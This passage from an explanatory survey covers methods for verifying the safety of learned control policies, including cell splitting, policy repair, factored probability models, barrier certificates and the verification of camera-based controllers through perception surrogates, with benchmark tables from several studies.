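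Researchers still see high dimensions as a barrier to these proofs. Kresse and colleagues call them the most important future challenge. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses graphics processors to speed up a splitting verifier, but warns that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of variables and can eventually make verification intractable.

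### Has any study changed only the number of variables?

No published study of learned policies appears to change the number of state variables while holding everything else fixed. Kong and colleagues come closest, with a random process whose equations keep the same form as variables are added. Their splitting method produced these results, averaged over five runs:

| Variables | Cells | Time | Time per cell |
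|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 s | 0.02 s |
| 3 | 7,319 | 640 s | 0.09 s |
| 4 | 61,228 | 4,241 s | 0.07 s |
| 5 | 342,208 | 114,282 s | 0.33 s |

From two variables to five, the number of cells rose 564-fold and the time more than 8,000-fold, to almost 32 hours. The number of cells still grew more slowly than it would in a uniform grid of fixed resolution. The 607 cells in two dimensions are equivalent to about 25 intervals per variable. Keeping that resolution in five dimensions would have taken about nine million cells, but the method used the equivalent of only 13 intervals per variable.

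Some of that saving may have come from an easier problem. The unsafe region filled 10% of the space with two variables but only 0.01% with five. The certificate network's second hidden layer also shrank from 64 neurons to 16 for the last two rows. The policy was a fixed linear rule, not a learned one, and the times include training the certificate. The results show steep growth for this method, but they do not isolate the effect of dimension on verifying a neural policy.

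The number of cells also depends on the system. In the same paper, the tilt-rotor aircraft has three variables but needed 167,411 cells, 23 times as many as the random process needed with three variables and more than it needed with four. Part of the difference may come from training the aircraft's policy and certificate together.

Vinzent and colleagues' block-moving problems also grow in regular steps, from four blocks to six to eight. With the smallest networks and no move costs, verification took about 30 times as long for six blocks as for four, and 114 times as long for eight as for six. However, each problem had its own trained policy, so the policy changed along with the number of variables.

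*SCORE* (2026) tested several methods on a linear system with no learned policy, increasing the number of state variables. Methods that combined neural networks with constraint solvers failed beyond two variables, and a method based on polynomial optimisation reached its limit at 20. A statistical method handled 500, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a proof.

The effect of adding state variables is hard to isolate because a policy with more inputs is a different policy and usually has to be retrained. Researchers could partly avoid this by adding variables that affect neither the policy nor safety. Whether the policy is safe would not change, so any increase in computation would come from the verifier. A splitting rule that always cuts the widest side might waste many splits on the new variables, whereas a rule that weights each side's width by the slope along that side would give them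 a score of zero.

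## What can slow that growth?

Better splitting rules can reduce the number of cells, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Researchers have therefore also tried to make the problem easier to check. They train policies that take one action in each cell, build models that store each variable's behaviour separately, or replace the cells with a single function that proves safety.

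### Training the policy on the cells

A verifier normally has to bound what the network may do across a whole cell, which takes time and gives loose results. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed this step by training the network on cells instead of individual states. For a car with a position and a speed, the network's four inputs are the lower and upper ends of the cell's range for each variable. Every state in a cell produces the same inputs and therefore the same action. The verifier runs the network once per cell, applies the action to the whole cell, and draws an arrow to every cell that the resulting box touches.

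The size of the network then hardly matters, but the number of cells still does. Checking a pendulum policy took two seconds, because its runs reached only about 1,100 cells. Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, took 19 minutes and 1.3 million cells. The verifier hit its limit of 10 million cells on two other tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (four variables) and keeping four cars in a line (seven variables), after four and six hours respectively. It had found no violation by then, but it had not proved those policies safe because the search was unfinished.

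Larger cells would have made these searches shorter. In the Mountain Car and pole-balancing tasks, however, policies trained on finer cells earned higher rewards.

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy on coarse cells and checks whether it satisfies the property. If the check fails, the tool splits the cells where the property fails, retrains the policy and checks it again. To avoid producing 2^d pieces at each split, it divides only the ranges of the variables that appear in the property. For example, if the property requires the car to eventually reach a certain position, Trainify halves the range of positions but not the range of speeds.

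This limits the number of cells but can miss an important cut. If a property mentions only the distance to an obstacle, Trainify never separates fast cars from slow ones in the same cell. Retraining might still fix the problem by making the policy brake throughout the cell, but slow cars would then brake unnecessarily. Trainify also doesn't test whether a failing path is a false alarm, so it may retrain a policy that was already safe.

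On six control tasks, Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and property. Verisig 2.0, a reachable-set verifier, proved eight of the 16 for policies trained in the ordinary way. It does not support the properties in six of the others. It reached no verdict on the last two, and simulations found real violations in both. The table compares verification times where both tools succeeded, using one property per task. B1 is a small nonlinear benchmark, and Tora is a cart with a rotating arm.

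| Task | Hidden layers × neurons | Trainify, per round | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 × 16 | 27 s | 46 s |
| | 2 × 200 | 29 s | 3,709 s |
| B1 | 2 × 20 | 89 s | 4.6 s |
| | 2 × 100 | 66 s | 28 s |
| Tora | 3 × 100 | 1,132 s | 1,271 s |
| | 3 × 200 | 1,242 s | 6,829 s |

Trainify's verification times barely change with network size, while Verisig's rise steeply. However, the comparison understates Trainify's total time because its figures cover only one round of verification. Each round of training took another 32 to 495 seconds on these tasks, and a proof may need several rounds.

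Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to policies that choose actions at random. Their network gives one set of action probabilities for each cell, so the probability spread is zero everywhere and Bacci and Parker's rule never splits a cell. The verifier gets the probabilities by running the network, without solving optimisation problems. It then builds a Markov decision process and computes upper bounds on the probability of becoming unsafe. Reusing cells that the model already contains slows the growth over time. Yang and colleagues report tighter bounds over longer runs than the leading earlier method, with less computation.

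### Repairing a few cells after a failed proof

Retraining changes the policy everywhere, so fixing one failure may cause another. Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, instead changes the action only in selected cells.

Their policies are Boolean circuits made mainly of lookup tables, each storing an output of 0 or 1 for every combination of six binary inputs. Developers can train these circuits with gradients, much as they train ordinary networks. The circuit first compares each state variable with a series of thresholds, which define the cells. In the spacecraft-docking task, 161 thresholds for each of four variables produce 162⁴ cells, or about 690 million.

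ReachECO follows boxes of reachable states forward until one might become unsafe at the next step. It then looks for a different action in that box's cell. If no action works, it goes back one step and looks for a way to stay safe for two steps, then goes back again and looks for three, and so on.

Suppose a car is 6 metres from an obstacle and moves 3 metres per step. Each time it brakes, its speed drops by 1 metre per step before it moves. The original policy never brakes.

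1. The car moves to 3 metres and would hit the obstacle on the next step. Braking there leaves it 1 metre away with a speed of 2, so ReachECO tries that change.
2. The new check fails at 1 metre, because even braking moves the car forward by another metre. ReachECO records this state as a losing state, from which no available action can prevent a crash.
3. Going back to 3 metres, it finds that braking leads to the losing state and not braking leads to a crash. This is therefore a losing state too.
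4. Going back to 6 metres, it finds that braking three times takes the car to 4 metres, then 3, where it stops. The repair has to start here.

Each successful search limits which actions the policy may take in certain cells. Searches from different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one assignment of actions that satisfies all the limits and stays close to the original policy. ReachECO then rechecks the repaired policy from the earliest step the change could affect.

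Some failures come from merging boxes to save time. When a merged box fails, ReachECO recomputes the step with separate boxes. If the failure disappears, ReachECO stops merging in that cell at that step and leaves the policy unchanged. Other false alarms come from loose bounds on the motion. In those cases ReachECO changes an action, even though the original action may have been safe.

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always stops and that any policy it certifies is safe in the model. If it searches every action and the solver has enough time, it also finds a repair whenever the grid allows a policy that the verifier's bounds can prove safe. Trying every action is too slow for long searches, so the experiments used a small set of actions or a simple backup controller.

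| Task | Variables | Failures in simulation before repair | Change to the policy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, five policies | 2 | 12 to 33% of runs | 12.6% of states | 19 s |
| Docking, policy 1 | 4 | None | 5 cells | 15 min |
| Docking, policy 2 | 4 | None | None | 23 min |
| Docking, policy 3 | 4 | 24% of runs | 3,309 cells | 65 min |
| Car with two obstacles | 4 | None in 1,000 runs | 39 cells | 42 s |

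The times include verification, and the cruise-control figures for change and time are averages. All the repaired policies passed the safety check, including those that had often failed in simulation. In the obstacle task, loose bounds led the check to find a possible violation after three steps, although none of the 1,000 simulated runs had failed. The simulated runs almost never visited some of the cells that ReachECO changed, so those changes may have prevented rare failures or may have been responses to false alarms.

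A repair that affects few cells can still need a large circuit. The patch for the third docking policy added about 6,400 lookup tables, roughly three times the 2,048 in the policy's two layers.

### What does the restriction cost in performance?

Restricting policies to one action per cell did not lower reward much in these experiments. Trainify's policies did at least as well as ordinary ones in eight of ten comparisons. In the other two, they did about 12% worse, but both came from a task where the ordinary policies sometimes failed to reach the target. The repaired docking policies scored 1 to 3% below an ordinary neural policy without such a proof.

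Repair can also raise the reward. In cruise control, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 when ReachECO was given the exact set of states from which braking could still prevent a collision. The reward included a large penalty for collisions, so preventing them raised the average. Retraining with the same information also led to a proof, but it changed the action in 97% of states, compared with 8% for ReachECO.

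These comparisons cover only tasks with up to four variables. Kresse and colleagues cite earlier work in which circuit policies performed about as well as ordinary networks at controlling a simulated humanoid, a much larger task, but they report no safety proof for it. Training on cells makes each cell faster to check but doesn't change the number of cells. With 12 variables, the thresholds from the docking task would define about 3 × 10²⁶ cells, and a proof would be practical only if runs reached a tiny fraction of them.

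### Storing each variable separately

When the environment has random disturbances, the table of transition probabilities can fill a computer's memory before the number of cells becomes a problem. Dividing each of d variables into m intervals gives m^d cells, and an interval MDP may need a lower and an upper bound for every pair of cells, or 2m^(2d) numbers for each action.

*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) describes a model that stores the bounds for each variable separately. For each current cell, the model stores bounds on the probability that the next value of x falls in each interval of x, and likewise for y and the other variables. This takes 2d × m^(d+1) numbers per action.

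They tested a linear system with seven variables, each divided into eight intervals. An ordinary interval MDP would have needed about 70 terabytes, but theirs used 2.3 gigabytes. It guaranteed a 0.952 probability, on average, of staying safe for ten steps.

Separate storage can also tighten the bounds. Suppose two robots each take the left or right lane and collide if they take the same one. From some cell, each robot goes left with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, independently of the other.

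| Calculation | Upper bound on the probability of collision |
|---|---|
| Exact, with independent robots | 0.52 |
| Mathiesen and colleagues' procedure | 0.60 |
| Interval MDP made by multiplying the bounds | 0.68 |

The exact figure is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Multiplying the bounds gives each of the four outcomes a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. An adversary can then assign 0.16 to each safe outcome and the remaining 0.68 to collisions, although no pair of independent robots could behave this way. Mathiesen and colleagues' procedure lets the adversary choose the second robot's probability after seeing where the first one went. This is less accurate than the exact calculation but faster for large models.

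Even with the memory saving, the seven-variable model still has 8⁷ (about 2.1 million) cells, and the verifier has to compute a safety probability for each one. Adding the seventh variable increased the total time from about six minutes to 3.9 hours. If the time grew by the same factor again, eight variables would take about six days.

Separate storage also limits splitting. The cells must form a regular grid, so splitting one troublesome cell along a variable also splits every other cell with the same range of that variable. Mathiesen and colleagues list this as a limitation because earlier work has found benefits in using cells of different sizes.

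The approach can also help when the probabilities are estimated from samples. With four variables and ten intervals for each, Nazeri and colleagues would estimate 40 probabilities per cell and action instead of 10,000, ignoring moves outside the grid. With fewer estimates, each can be given a larger share of the permitted chance of error, which makes its confidence interval narrower.

### When variables are strongly coupled

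Separate storage is sound only if the disturbances that affect different variables are independent. In the robot example, suppose a gust pushes both robots left half the time and right the other half. Each robot still goes left with probability 0.5, which is inside its interval, but the robots always collide. Assuming independence would give a collision probability of at most 0.60, but the true probability is 1.

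One robot's movement may still depend on the other's current position, because the model stores separate bounds for every combination of current positions. Only the random parts of the movements have to be independent, and Nazeri and colleagues note that changing the coordinates can sometimes make them independent. Mathiesen and colleagues' method can also combine several models, which in this example would mean one for each wind direction.

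A policy that chooses actions at random creates a similar dependence, because one random choice may change several variables at once. Using one model per action might solve this, but Mathiesen and colleagues did not test it on learned policies.

The table could be much smaller if each variable depended on only a few others. With seven variables, eight intervals for each and no choice of actions, the separate tables hold about 235 million numbers. If each variable's next value depended only on its own current value and that of one neighbour, 7,168 would be enough. Nazeri and colleagues leave this reduction to future work and point out that a compact table of transitions does not guarantee a compact table of results. A neural policy could also undo much of the reduction, because an action that depends on every variable makes everything it affects depend on every variable too.

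Other methods verify groups of variables as separate subsystems and then combine the results. The small-gain condition, for example, can justify this. It requires disturbances to shrink as they travel around a loop of subsystems. In a loop of two, if the first subsystem passes on 50% of a disturbance and the second passes on 80% of what it receives, 40% returns to the first and the disturbance dies away. If the first instead passed on 150%, 120% would return and the condition would fail.

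The property can also help identify which details matter. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) groups states that satisfy or violate a property for the same reasons. On several standard benchmarks, this produced small models that were good enough for computing near-optimal policies. The groupings often also worked for much larger versions of the same problem, so those versions might not need to be analysed from scratch.

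### Replacing the cells with a certificate

A certificate is a function whose values prove that a system is safe. One type, a barrier function B, gives each state a number and must satisfy three conditions:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- From any state where B is at most 0, the next state also has B at most 0.

If all three conditions hold, no run can become unsafe, so the verifier needs to examine only one step instead of whole runs. A Lyapunov function is similar but must decrease at each step, which can prove that the system settles at a goal.

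In the earlier example, the policy chooses −x/2, so each step halves x. Runs start in [−1, 1], and states with x ≥ 2 are unsafe. The function B(x) = |x| − 1 is at most 0 at the start and at least 1 in the unsafe region. Halving x never increases |x|, so B also satisfies the third condition. The system is therefore safe for any number of steps.

With a neural policy, the verifier still has to prove the third condition for every state where B is at most 0, which may require splitting that region. If it bounds the action separately from the state over [−1, 1], as before, it can only place the next state within [−1.5, 1.5]. B could then be as high as 0.5, so the check fails. If it splits [−1, 1] at 0, the next state lies in [−0.5, 1] for one half and [−1, 0.5] for the other. B is at most 0 on both ranges, so one split is enough to prove safety for all time.

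Real certificates often need many more splits. The learned barrier functions described earlier needed thousands of regions, and Kong and colleagues' five-variable process needed hundreds of thousands of cells. A certificate has to be checked over only one time step, but its conditions must hold throughout a region with as many dimensions as the state space. A forward search can skip the parts of that region that no run reaches.

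A good certificate can still save a lot of time. In Kresse and colleagues' cruise-control task, a simple formula says that braking can prevent a collision if the gap is greater than v²/200 metres, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. A car closing at 20 metres per second therefore needs more than 2 metres. (The task allows unrealistically strong braking, about ten times the acceleration due to gravity.) For the smaller of two starting regions, verification and repair took 163 seconds on average without any information about losing states, 29 seconds when ReachECO recorded losing states as it found them, and 3 seconds with the formula.

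Most systems have no such formula, so researchers search for certificates with polynomial optimisation, linear programming or neural networks. According to Kresse and colleagues, Mandal and colleagues (2024) trained a certificate and a controller together, which moves the difficulty to checking the certificate. For random systems, Mathiesen and colleagues warn that barrier functions tend to give more conservative probability bounds than cell-based methods.

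None of the certificates described so far proves the safety of a large neural policy controlling a system with dozens of strongly coupled variables. Kong and colleagues handled only three variables with a learned policy. *SCORE* handled 20 using polynomial optimisation, but for a linear system without a learned policy.

### Letting a language model propose the certificate

A certificate can come from any source, because the solver checks it before the proof relies on it. A language model could therefore suggest barrier functions, or predicates for the counterexample loop, without making the proof less reliable, though bad suggestions would waste computing time. A good suggestion might replace thousands of cells with a short formula, but the solver would still have to check the conditions over the whole region, which could require splitting it again if the policy is a neural network.

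Using a language model to write part of the verifier is riskier. Kresse and colleagues used generative AI to help derive the first versions of the formulas that enclose the system's motion between decisions. An error in these formulas could make an unsafe policy appear safe, so the researchers reviewed the AI's technical contributions, and at least one of them independently verified the work.

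## Can a policy that sees through a camera be verified by splitting?

A greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels gives a policy 9,216 inputs. Halving the range of every pixel once would create 2^9,216 cells, a number with 2,775 digits, so no verifier can partition the space of images. Even the 8 by 16 images in a benchmark on aircraft taxiing would produce 2^128 cells, or about 3 × 10^38.

Nearly all combinations of pixel values are also visual noise, and no formula describes the ones a camera might record. Proofs about image classifiers usually avoid this problem by letting each pixel change only slightly. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that a small change in camera angle can alter every pixel, so the limits on pixel changes would have to be too loose to be useful.

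### Splitting the physical state instead

The camera images may have thousands of pixels, but the physical state behind them often has only a few variables. A verifier can split the space of those variables into cells and use a perception surrogate to map each cell to a set of images. The surrogate and the policy together form one network that takes the physical variables as inputs, so the methods for propagating sets of states still work.

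Splitting a cell now narrows the set of images indirectly, and how much it helps depends on the surrogate. Suppose a camera has one pixel, with brightness d/10 + z/10, where d is the distance to an obstacle and z, between −1 and 1, stands for everything else that affects the image. For distances from 6 to 7, the brightness ranges from 0.5 to 0.8. Halving the cell reduces the width of that range from 0.3 to 0.25, but further cuts in d cannot reduce it below 0.2, because z can still take any value. The verifier can also split z, which may tighten loose bounds, but the policy must still be safe for every value of z.

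### Image generators with a random input

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz and colleagues used a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) as the surrogate. A generator is trained to produce images that a second network, trained alongside it, cannot distinguish from the training images. The generator takes as input the physical state and random numbers, called latent inputs, which account for differences between images taken in the same state.

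The taxiing aircraft has two state variables, its distance from the centre line and its heading error. Katz and colleagues divided this state space into 128 × 128 cells and gave the image generator two latent inputs. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof covers every image the generator can produce with latent inputs between −0.8 and 0.8. They had started with a range of −1 to 1 but narrowed it because values near the ends often produced images with visible defects.

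One way to check a generator against the camera is to calculate how closely it can reproduce each training image. This check exposed one generator that had failed to reproduce large parts of the dashed centre line. However, the training images came from a flight simulator and covered 200 metres of one runway. The policy can also choose a different action for a generated image even when its pixel values are close to those of a training image.

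Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, applied the approach to the emergency-braking task and found that the grid caused much of the looseness. Each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. A car 59.4 to 60 metres from the obstacle, moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second, travels at most 1.5 centimetres in a control step of 0.05 seconds, but this can take it into the next cell. The verifier then has to count that whole cell as reachable, including states 0.6 metres closer to the obstacle. After about 100 steps, the abstraction includes a collision.

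As a result, the one-step analysis proved none of the 10,000 cells safe. Cai and colleagues reduced the error by joining several steps into one large network and rounding to the grid only after the last step. Joining two steps proved 384 cells safe and joining three proved 2,669, but longer sequences made the network too large to analyse. Letting the policy act five times a second instead of 20 cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, although simulations then found 4.4% more unsafe cells. Cai and colleagues say that these proofs do not guarantee safety in the real world.

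### Calculating the image from geometry

Estornell and colleagues calculate how the image changes instead of using a learned surrogate. They separate a scene into objects, such as the two arms of a robot, and describe how each object rotates or moves across the image as the state changes. The verifier bounds every pixel of each object, combines the objects into one image, and passes the resulting bounds through the policy and the dynamics.

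If the scene follows these rules, the computed sets contain every state that the system can reach. The method is therefore well suited to simple simulated tasks, where a program draws the scene in much the same way. A real scene would have to separate cleanly into known objects, and the researchers say that applying the results outside simulation would require further guarantees.

Estornell and colleagues tested policies that use colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 inputs, and obtained useful reachable sets for several steps. Bounding one set of images at this size took 4 seconds for a pendulum, 17 for a pole balanced on a cart and 26 for the two-armed robot. At 26 seconds a step, following 1,000 cells for 20 steps would take about six days on one machine. They did not split cells in these tests, but they expect splitting to tighten the bounds.

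### One image for each state

A deterministic world model has no latent input, so it produces exactly one image for each state. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, trained such a model to reproduce the parts of an image that affect the policy. They covered one small patch of the image at a time and measured how much the policy's action changed. They then gave more weight in training to errors in the patches that changed the action most. A second term in the training objective penalised any difference between the policy's actions on the original and generated images.

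The researchers compared this model with a cGAN on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a pendulum and emergency braking. They measured tightness using robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies or violates the property. For example, if a car must stop between 0 and 3.5 metres from an obstacle, a run that ends 1 metre away has a robustness of 1. For a box of starting states, the verifier computes an interval that contains the robustness of every run. If the interval includes both negative and positive values, the box is undecided.

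| Task | Surrogate | Mean action error | Deviation from original runs | Width of robustness interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | cGAN | 0.064 | 5.49% | 0.963 |
| | Deterministic | 0.014 | 0.80% | 0.014 |
| MountainCar | cGAN | 0.311 | 3.52% | 0.322 |
| | Deterministic | 0.018 | 0.07% | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | cGAN | 0.020 | 0.13% | 1.533 |
| | Deterministic | 0.013 | 0.08% | 0.793 |
| Braking | cGAN | 0.123 | 5.26% | 1.832 |
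| | Deterministic | 0.025 | 4.45% | 0.477 |

The deviation is the average difference between runs with the original images and runs with the surrogate, as a share of each variable's range. The intervals were 1.9 to 69 times narrower with the deterministic model.

Most of this comes from removing the latent input. On CartPole, removing it cut the width from 0.963 to 0.015 even without the training term for actions. That term mainly made the surrogate more faithful. On MountainCar, it reduced the deviation from 3.05% to 0.07%, though on CartPole the deviation rose from 0.46% to 0.80%. Giving the term too much weight made the images 2.8 to 10.8 times less accurate while barely improving the actions. Geng and colleagues note that a model trained this way fits the policy instead of the camera, so a new policy might need a new surrogate.

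The comparison also favours a deterministic model, because the researchers treat the camera as a fixed function of the state. A real camera may record different images of the same state in sunshine and at dusk, and a proof that assumes one image per state doesn't cover that variation. The fidelity tests measure average errors on simulated images, but extending a proof to the real camera would require a bound on the worst error.

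### Latent inputs with a physical meaning

The stochastic world models that Akinwande and colleagues introduced in September 2026 restore the variation in a form people can interpret. In their colour version of the braking task, the latent input is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof then covers a stated range of conditions, whereas a range of −0.8 to 0.8 for a random input does not correspond to any particular weather or lighting.

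The verifier lets the sun's height change freely between steps, so the proof also covers a sun that jumps from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. This is sound but stricter than necessary, and it may leave some safe cells undecided.

The model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the earlier colour generator. It also reproduced unseen images more accurately, scoring 0.823 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.489 for the generator. The images came from a driving simulator, and the researchers have not yet trained the model on real camera data.

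With this surrogate, Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe and found violations in 3,498. Almost all of the other 1,825 had not yet been analysed. The work had taken 550 hours on a graphics processor, and they estimate that finishing it would take about 3,600 hours in total. Working backward from a collision produced 4,216 of the proofs, while the stage that tightens the forward bounds and splits cells produced 156. The backward stage can also work on pieces of a cell, so these figures do not isolate the effect of splitting.

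The part of the policy that reads the image also affected how long verification took. In ten processor-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with a small convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, but only ten with a large attention network, which can relate distant parts of the image. The attention network estimated distances more than twice as accurately, however, with an average error of 0.17 metres instead of 0.38.

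### Splitting where the policy's actions diverge

Geng and colleagues also changed how the verifier splits cells. Their method, action-guided splitting, tries to classify as much of the starting region as possible within a fixed computing time, and it treats mixed and loose cells differently.

Before verification starts, the method simulates 1,000 runs with the surrogate and records the robustness of each. It then fits the results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness from any starting state and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The border between safe and unsafe starting states should lie where the predicted robustness crosses zero.

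The method then processes the cells as follows:

1. **Choose a cell.** It multiplies each cell's volume by an estimate of how likely the verifier is to settle it, then takes the cell with the highest result. The estimate is the smallest predicted margin in the cell divided by the width of its parent's robustness interval, up to a maximum of 1.
2. **Check it.** The verifier computes reachable sets for 20 steps and bounds the robustness. If the bounds show that every run satisfies the property, or that every run violates it, the cell is finished. The method skips this check and splits the cell straight away if the Gaussian process is too uncertain about the sign of the robustness.
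3. **Split a mixed cell.** If the predicted robustness changes sign within an undecided cell, the method treats the cell as mixed. It cuts along the variable that changes the prediction most.
4. **Split a loose cell.** For any other undecided cell, the method considers halving each variable in turn. It simulates one run from the centre of each half and adds up the differences between the policy's actions at every step. It cuts the variable with the largest total.

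Because the Gaussian process only guides the search, a poor prediction wastes time but can't make the proof unsound.

Step 4 can detect variables that the current image does not show. Suppose a camera shows the position of a cart but not its velocity, and simulations of three steps give these actions:

| Variable to halve | Actions from one half | Actions from the other half | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
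| Position | 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Velocity | 0.55, 0.50, 0.42 | 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 | 0.40 |

The two halves of the velocity range produce the same first image and action. ReluVal's slope-times-width rule uses only the current action, so it would give velocity a score of zero. Over the next two steps, the two halves take the cart to different positions. The images and actions then differ, so action-guided splitting splits the velocity range.

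Geng and colleagues had reason to concentrate on the images, because the image and policy together caused most of the looseness in the reachable sets. They measured this by comparing the full reachable sets with sets calculated from nearly exact action ranges, so that only the dynamics were loose. For example, if the true set has width 1, the calculation with nearly exact actions gives 1.5, and the full calculation gives 3, then the image and policy account for 1.5 of the total excess of 2, or 75%. In the experiments, their average share was between 67% and 78%, depending on the task, and it was higher for large boxes than for small ones.

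### How much of the starting region was settled?

The researchers allowed 400 seconds for each two-variable task and 800 for each four-variable task. The table shows the percentage of the starting region still undecided at the end. All the rules used the same bounding method, and all except the last two used the Gaussian process to order the cells.

| Splitting rule | MountainCar, 2 variables | Pendulum, 2 variables | CartPole, 4 variables | Braking, 4 variables |
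|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-guided | 1.01 | 4.31 | 8.18 | 55.55 |
| Every variable at once | 1.01 | 20.44 | 21.88 | 80.55 |
| Widest variable | 1.01 | 12.64 | 17.94 | 76.39 |
| Largest change in predicted robustness | 1.01 | 4.29 | 63.36 | 60.96 |
| Slope times width | 1.01 | 7.85 | 86.11 | 83.25 |
| Simulation-guided, widest variable | 0.94 | 37.37 | 33.29 | 96.28 |
| Every variable, largest cells first | 0.94 | 22.68 | 27.46 | 87.21 |

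On CartPole, action-guided splitting left 8.18% of the region undecided, compared with 21.88% for halving every variable, which splits each cell into 16. The best alternative, cutting the widest variable, left 17.94%. Action-guided splitting was also the only rule to decide 90% of the region within the time limit, which it did after 556 seconds.

The rule based on predicted robustness did badly on CartPole because it made only 6% of its cuts on the cart's velocity, compared with 34% for action-guided splitting. It rarely chose velocity because velocity hardly affects whether the pole stays up in the next 20 steps. But different velocities led to different images, which loosened the verifier's bounds on the actions.

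In the braking task, the two extra variables are the strength of the brakes and the car's deceleration without braking. Neither is visible to the camera, but action-guided splitting made 53% of its cuts on them and still left more than half of the region undecided. The choice of splitting rule hardly mattered on MountainCar, and on the pendulum the rule based on predicted robustness did just as well as action-guided splitting.

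The experiments don't show how much each half of the method contributes. Geng and colleagues tested the rule for mixed cells on every cell, but didn't test the rule for loose cells that way. They showed that good splitting cannot make up for very loose bounds. With a faster and cruder bounding method, the verifier checked more than 130,000 CartPole cells and settled none of them.

These proofs cover at most four physical variables, and the surrogate generates its images from only two of them. The runs last 20 steps, which is 0.4 seconds for CartPole, one second for the pendulum and two seconds for braking. Each policy has two small convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones. The proofs hold only for the surrogate, which Geng and colleagues say may handle cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting poorly.

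### Perception contracts

Some systems estimate the physical state from the image, then choose an action from that estimate. A verifier can leave the image out of the proof for such a system and bound the error in the estimate instead. This approach does not apply directly to policies that turn pixels straight into actions, because they produce no estimate.

A perception contract gives, for each true state, the set of estimates that the perception system is allowed to produce. The real estimates must fall within these sets, and the system that uses the estimates must be safe whichever permitted ones it receives. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents DaRePC, a method that looks for a contract meeting both conditions.

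DaRePC learns the permitted sets from sample images and computes the states the system could reach with them. If some of these states break the safety requirement, it splits the starting region and removes some environmental conditions, such as very dim light. It then learns a new contract and tries again. Unlike splitting cells, removing conditions makes the proof easier by narrowing the final claim.

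For an aircraft landing with six state variables, the method found a contract after 12 rounds. It had removed many conditions with very low or very high ambient light, as well as a range of sun angles where glare hid the runway markings. Eight of ten simulated landings under the removed conditions broke the requirement. For a racing drone with 12 state variables, the method took 23 rounds and kept a range of fog and light levels around clear, bright conditions.

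The safety proof assumes that every estimate falls within the sets the contracts permit, but in the samples used to build the contracts, only 92.4% of the aircraft's estimates and 72.4% of the drone's did. In 30 further simulated landings, 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the permitted sets, or about 14 per landing. All 30 landings met the safety requirement, but in one the aircraft left the computed reachable set, so the proof did not cover its trajectory.

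### Error bounds that depend on the state

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error over a whole run instead of one estimate at a time. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a limit for future errors by ranking past ones. Suppose researchers record 99 runs and note the largest perception error in each. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its largest error has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th smallest of the 99.

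A single limit may be too loose, because perception is often worse in some states than in others. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed. The method therefore divides the state space into regions and computes a separate limit for each. During the proof, the verifier applies the limit for whichever region the system is in.

Adding regions can loosen the error limits, because the regions share the permitted chance of error. If 99 runs all pass through five regions and the total chance is 5%, each region gets 1%, and its limit must be the largest error seen there. With ten regions, each gets 0.5%, and 99 runs are too few to give any finite limit. Splitting a region therefore requires more data, in addition to the extra computation that splitting a cell takes in an ordinary proof.

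A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries and divides up the permitted chance of error. It starts with random sets of cuts, keeps the better half, and combines and alters them into new ones. Sets score higher when they give tight limits in regions that the system visits often and early in a run, since early errors have more time to grow. An earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), produced much smaller reachable sets on MountainCar than limits that vary only with time did. The later version also covers a small racing car that senses its surroundings with a laser scanner.

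The extra regions complicate the proof. If a reachable set crosses several regions, the verifier has to follow each part separately with its own error limit, and the number of parts can grow quickly. The new version merges similar parts, which saves time but makes the sets larger.

This approach needs no image generator, so researchers could use errors measured on a real camera. The guarantee is statistical. If the permitted chance of error is 5%, at least 95% of runs stay within the computed sets, provided their starting states and perception errors follow the same distribution as the recorded data. The other 5% could include a rare starting state from which the system always fails. If the lighting or camera changes, the old limits may no longer hold, and researchers would need new runs in which they know the true state at every step.

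## Could splitting ever cover an agent in an open visual world?

Camera-based proofs have so far concerned closed scenes, such as a single runway or one obstacle on an otherwise empty road. The argument that they could one day cover open scenes, such as city streets, has four premises:

1. Safety usually depends on a few physical quantities, however many pixels the camera has.
2. A verifier can divide the ranges of those quantities into cells.
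3. A perception surrogate can imitate the camera closely enough for the proof to hold in reality.
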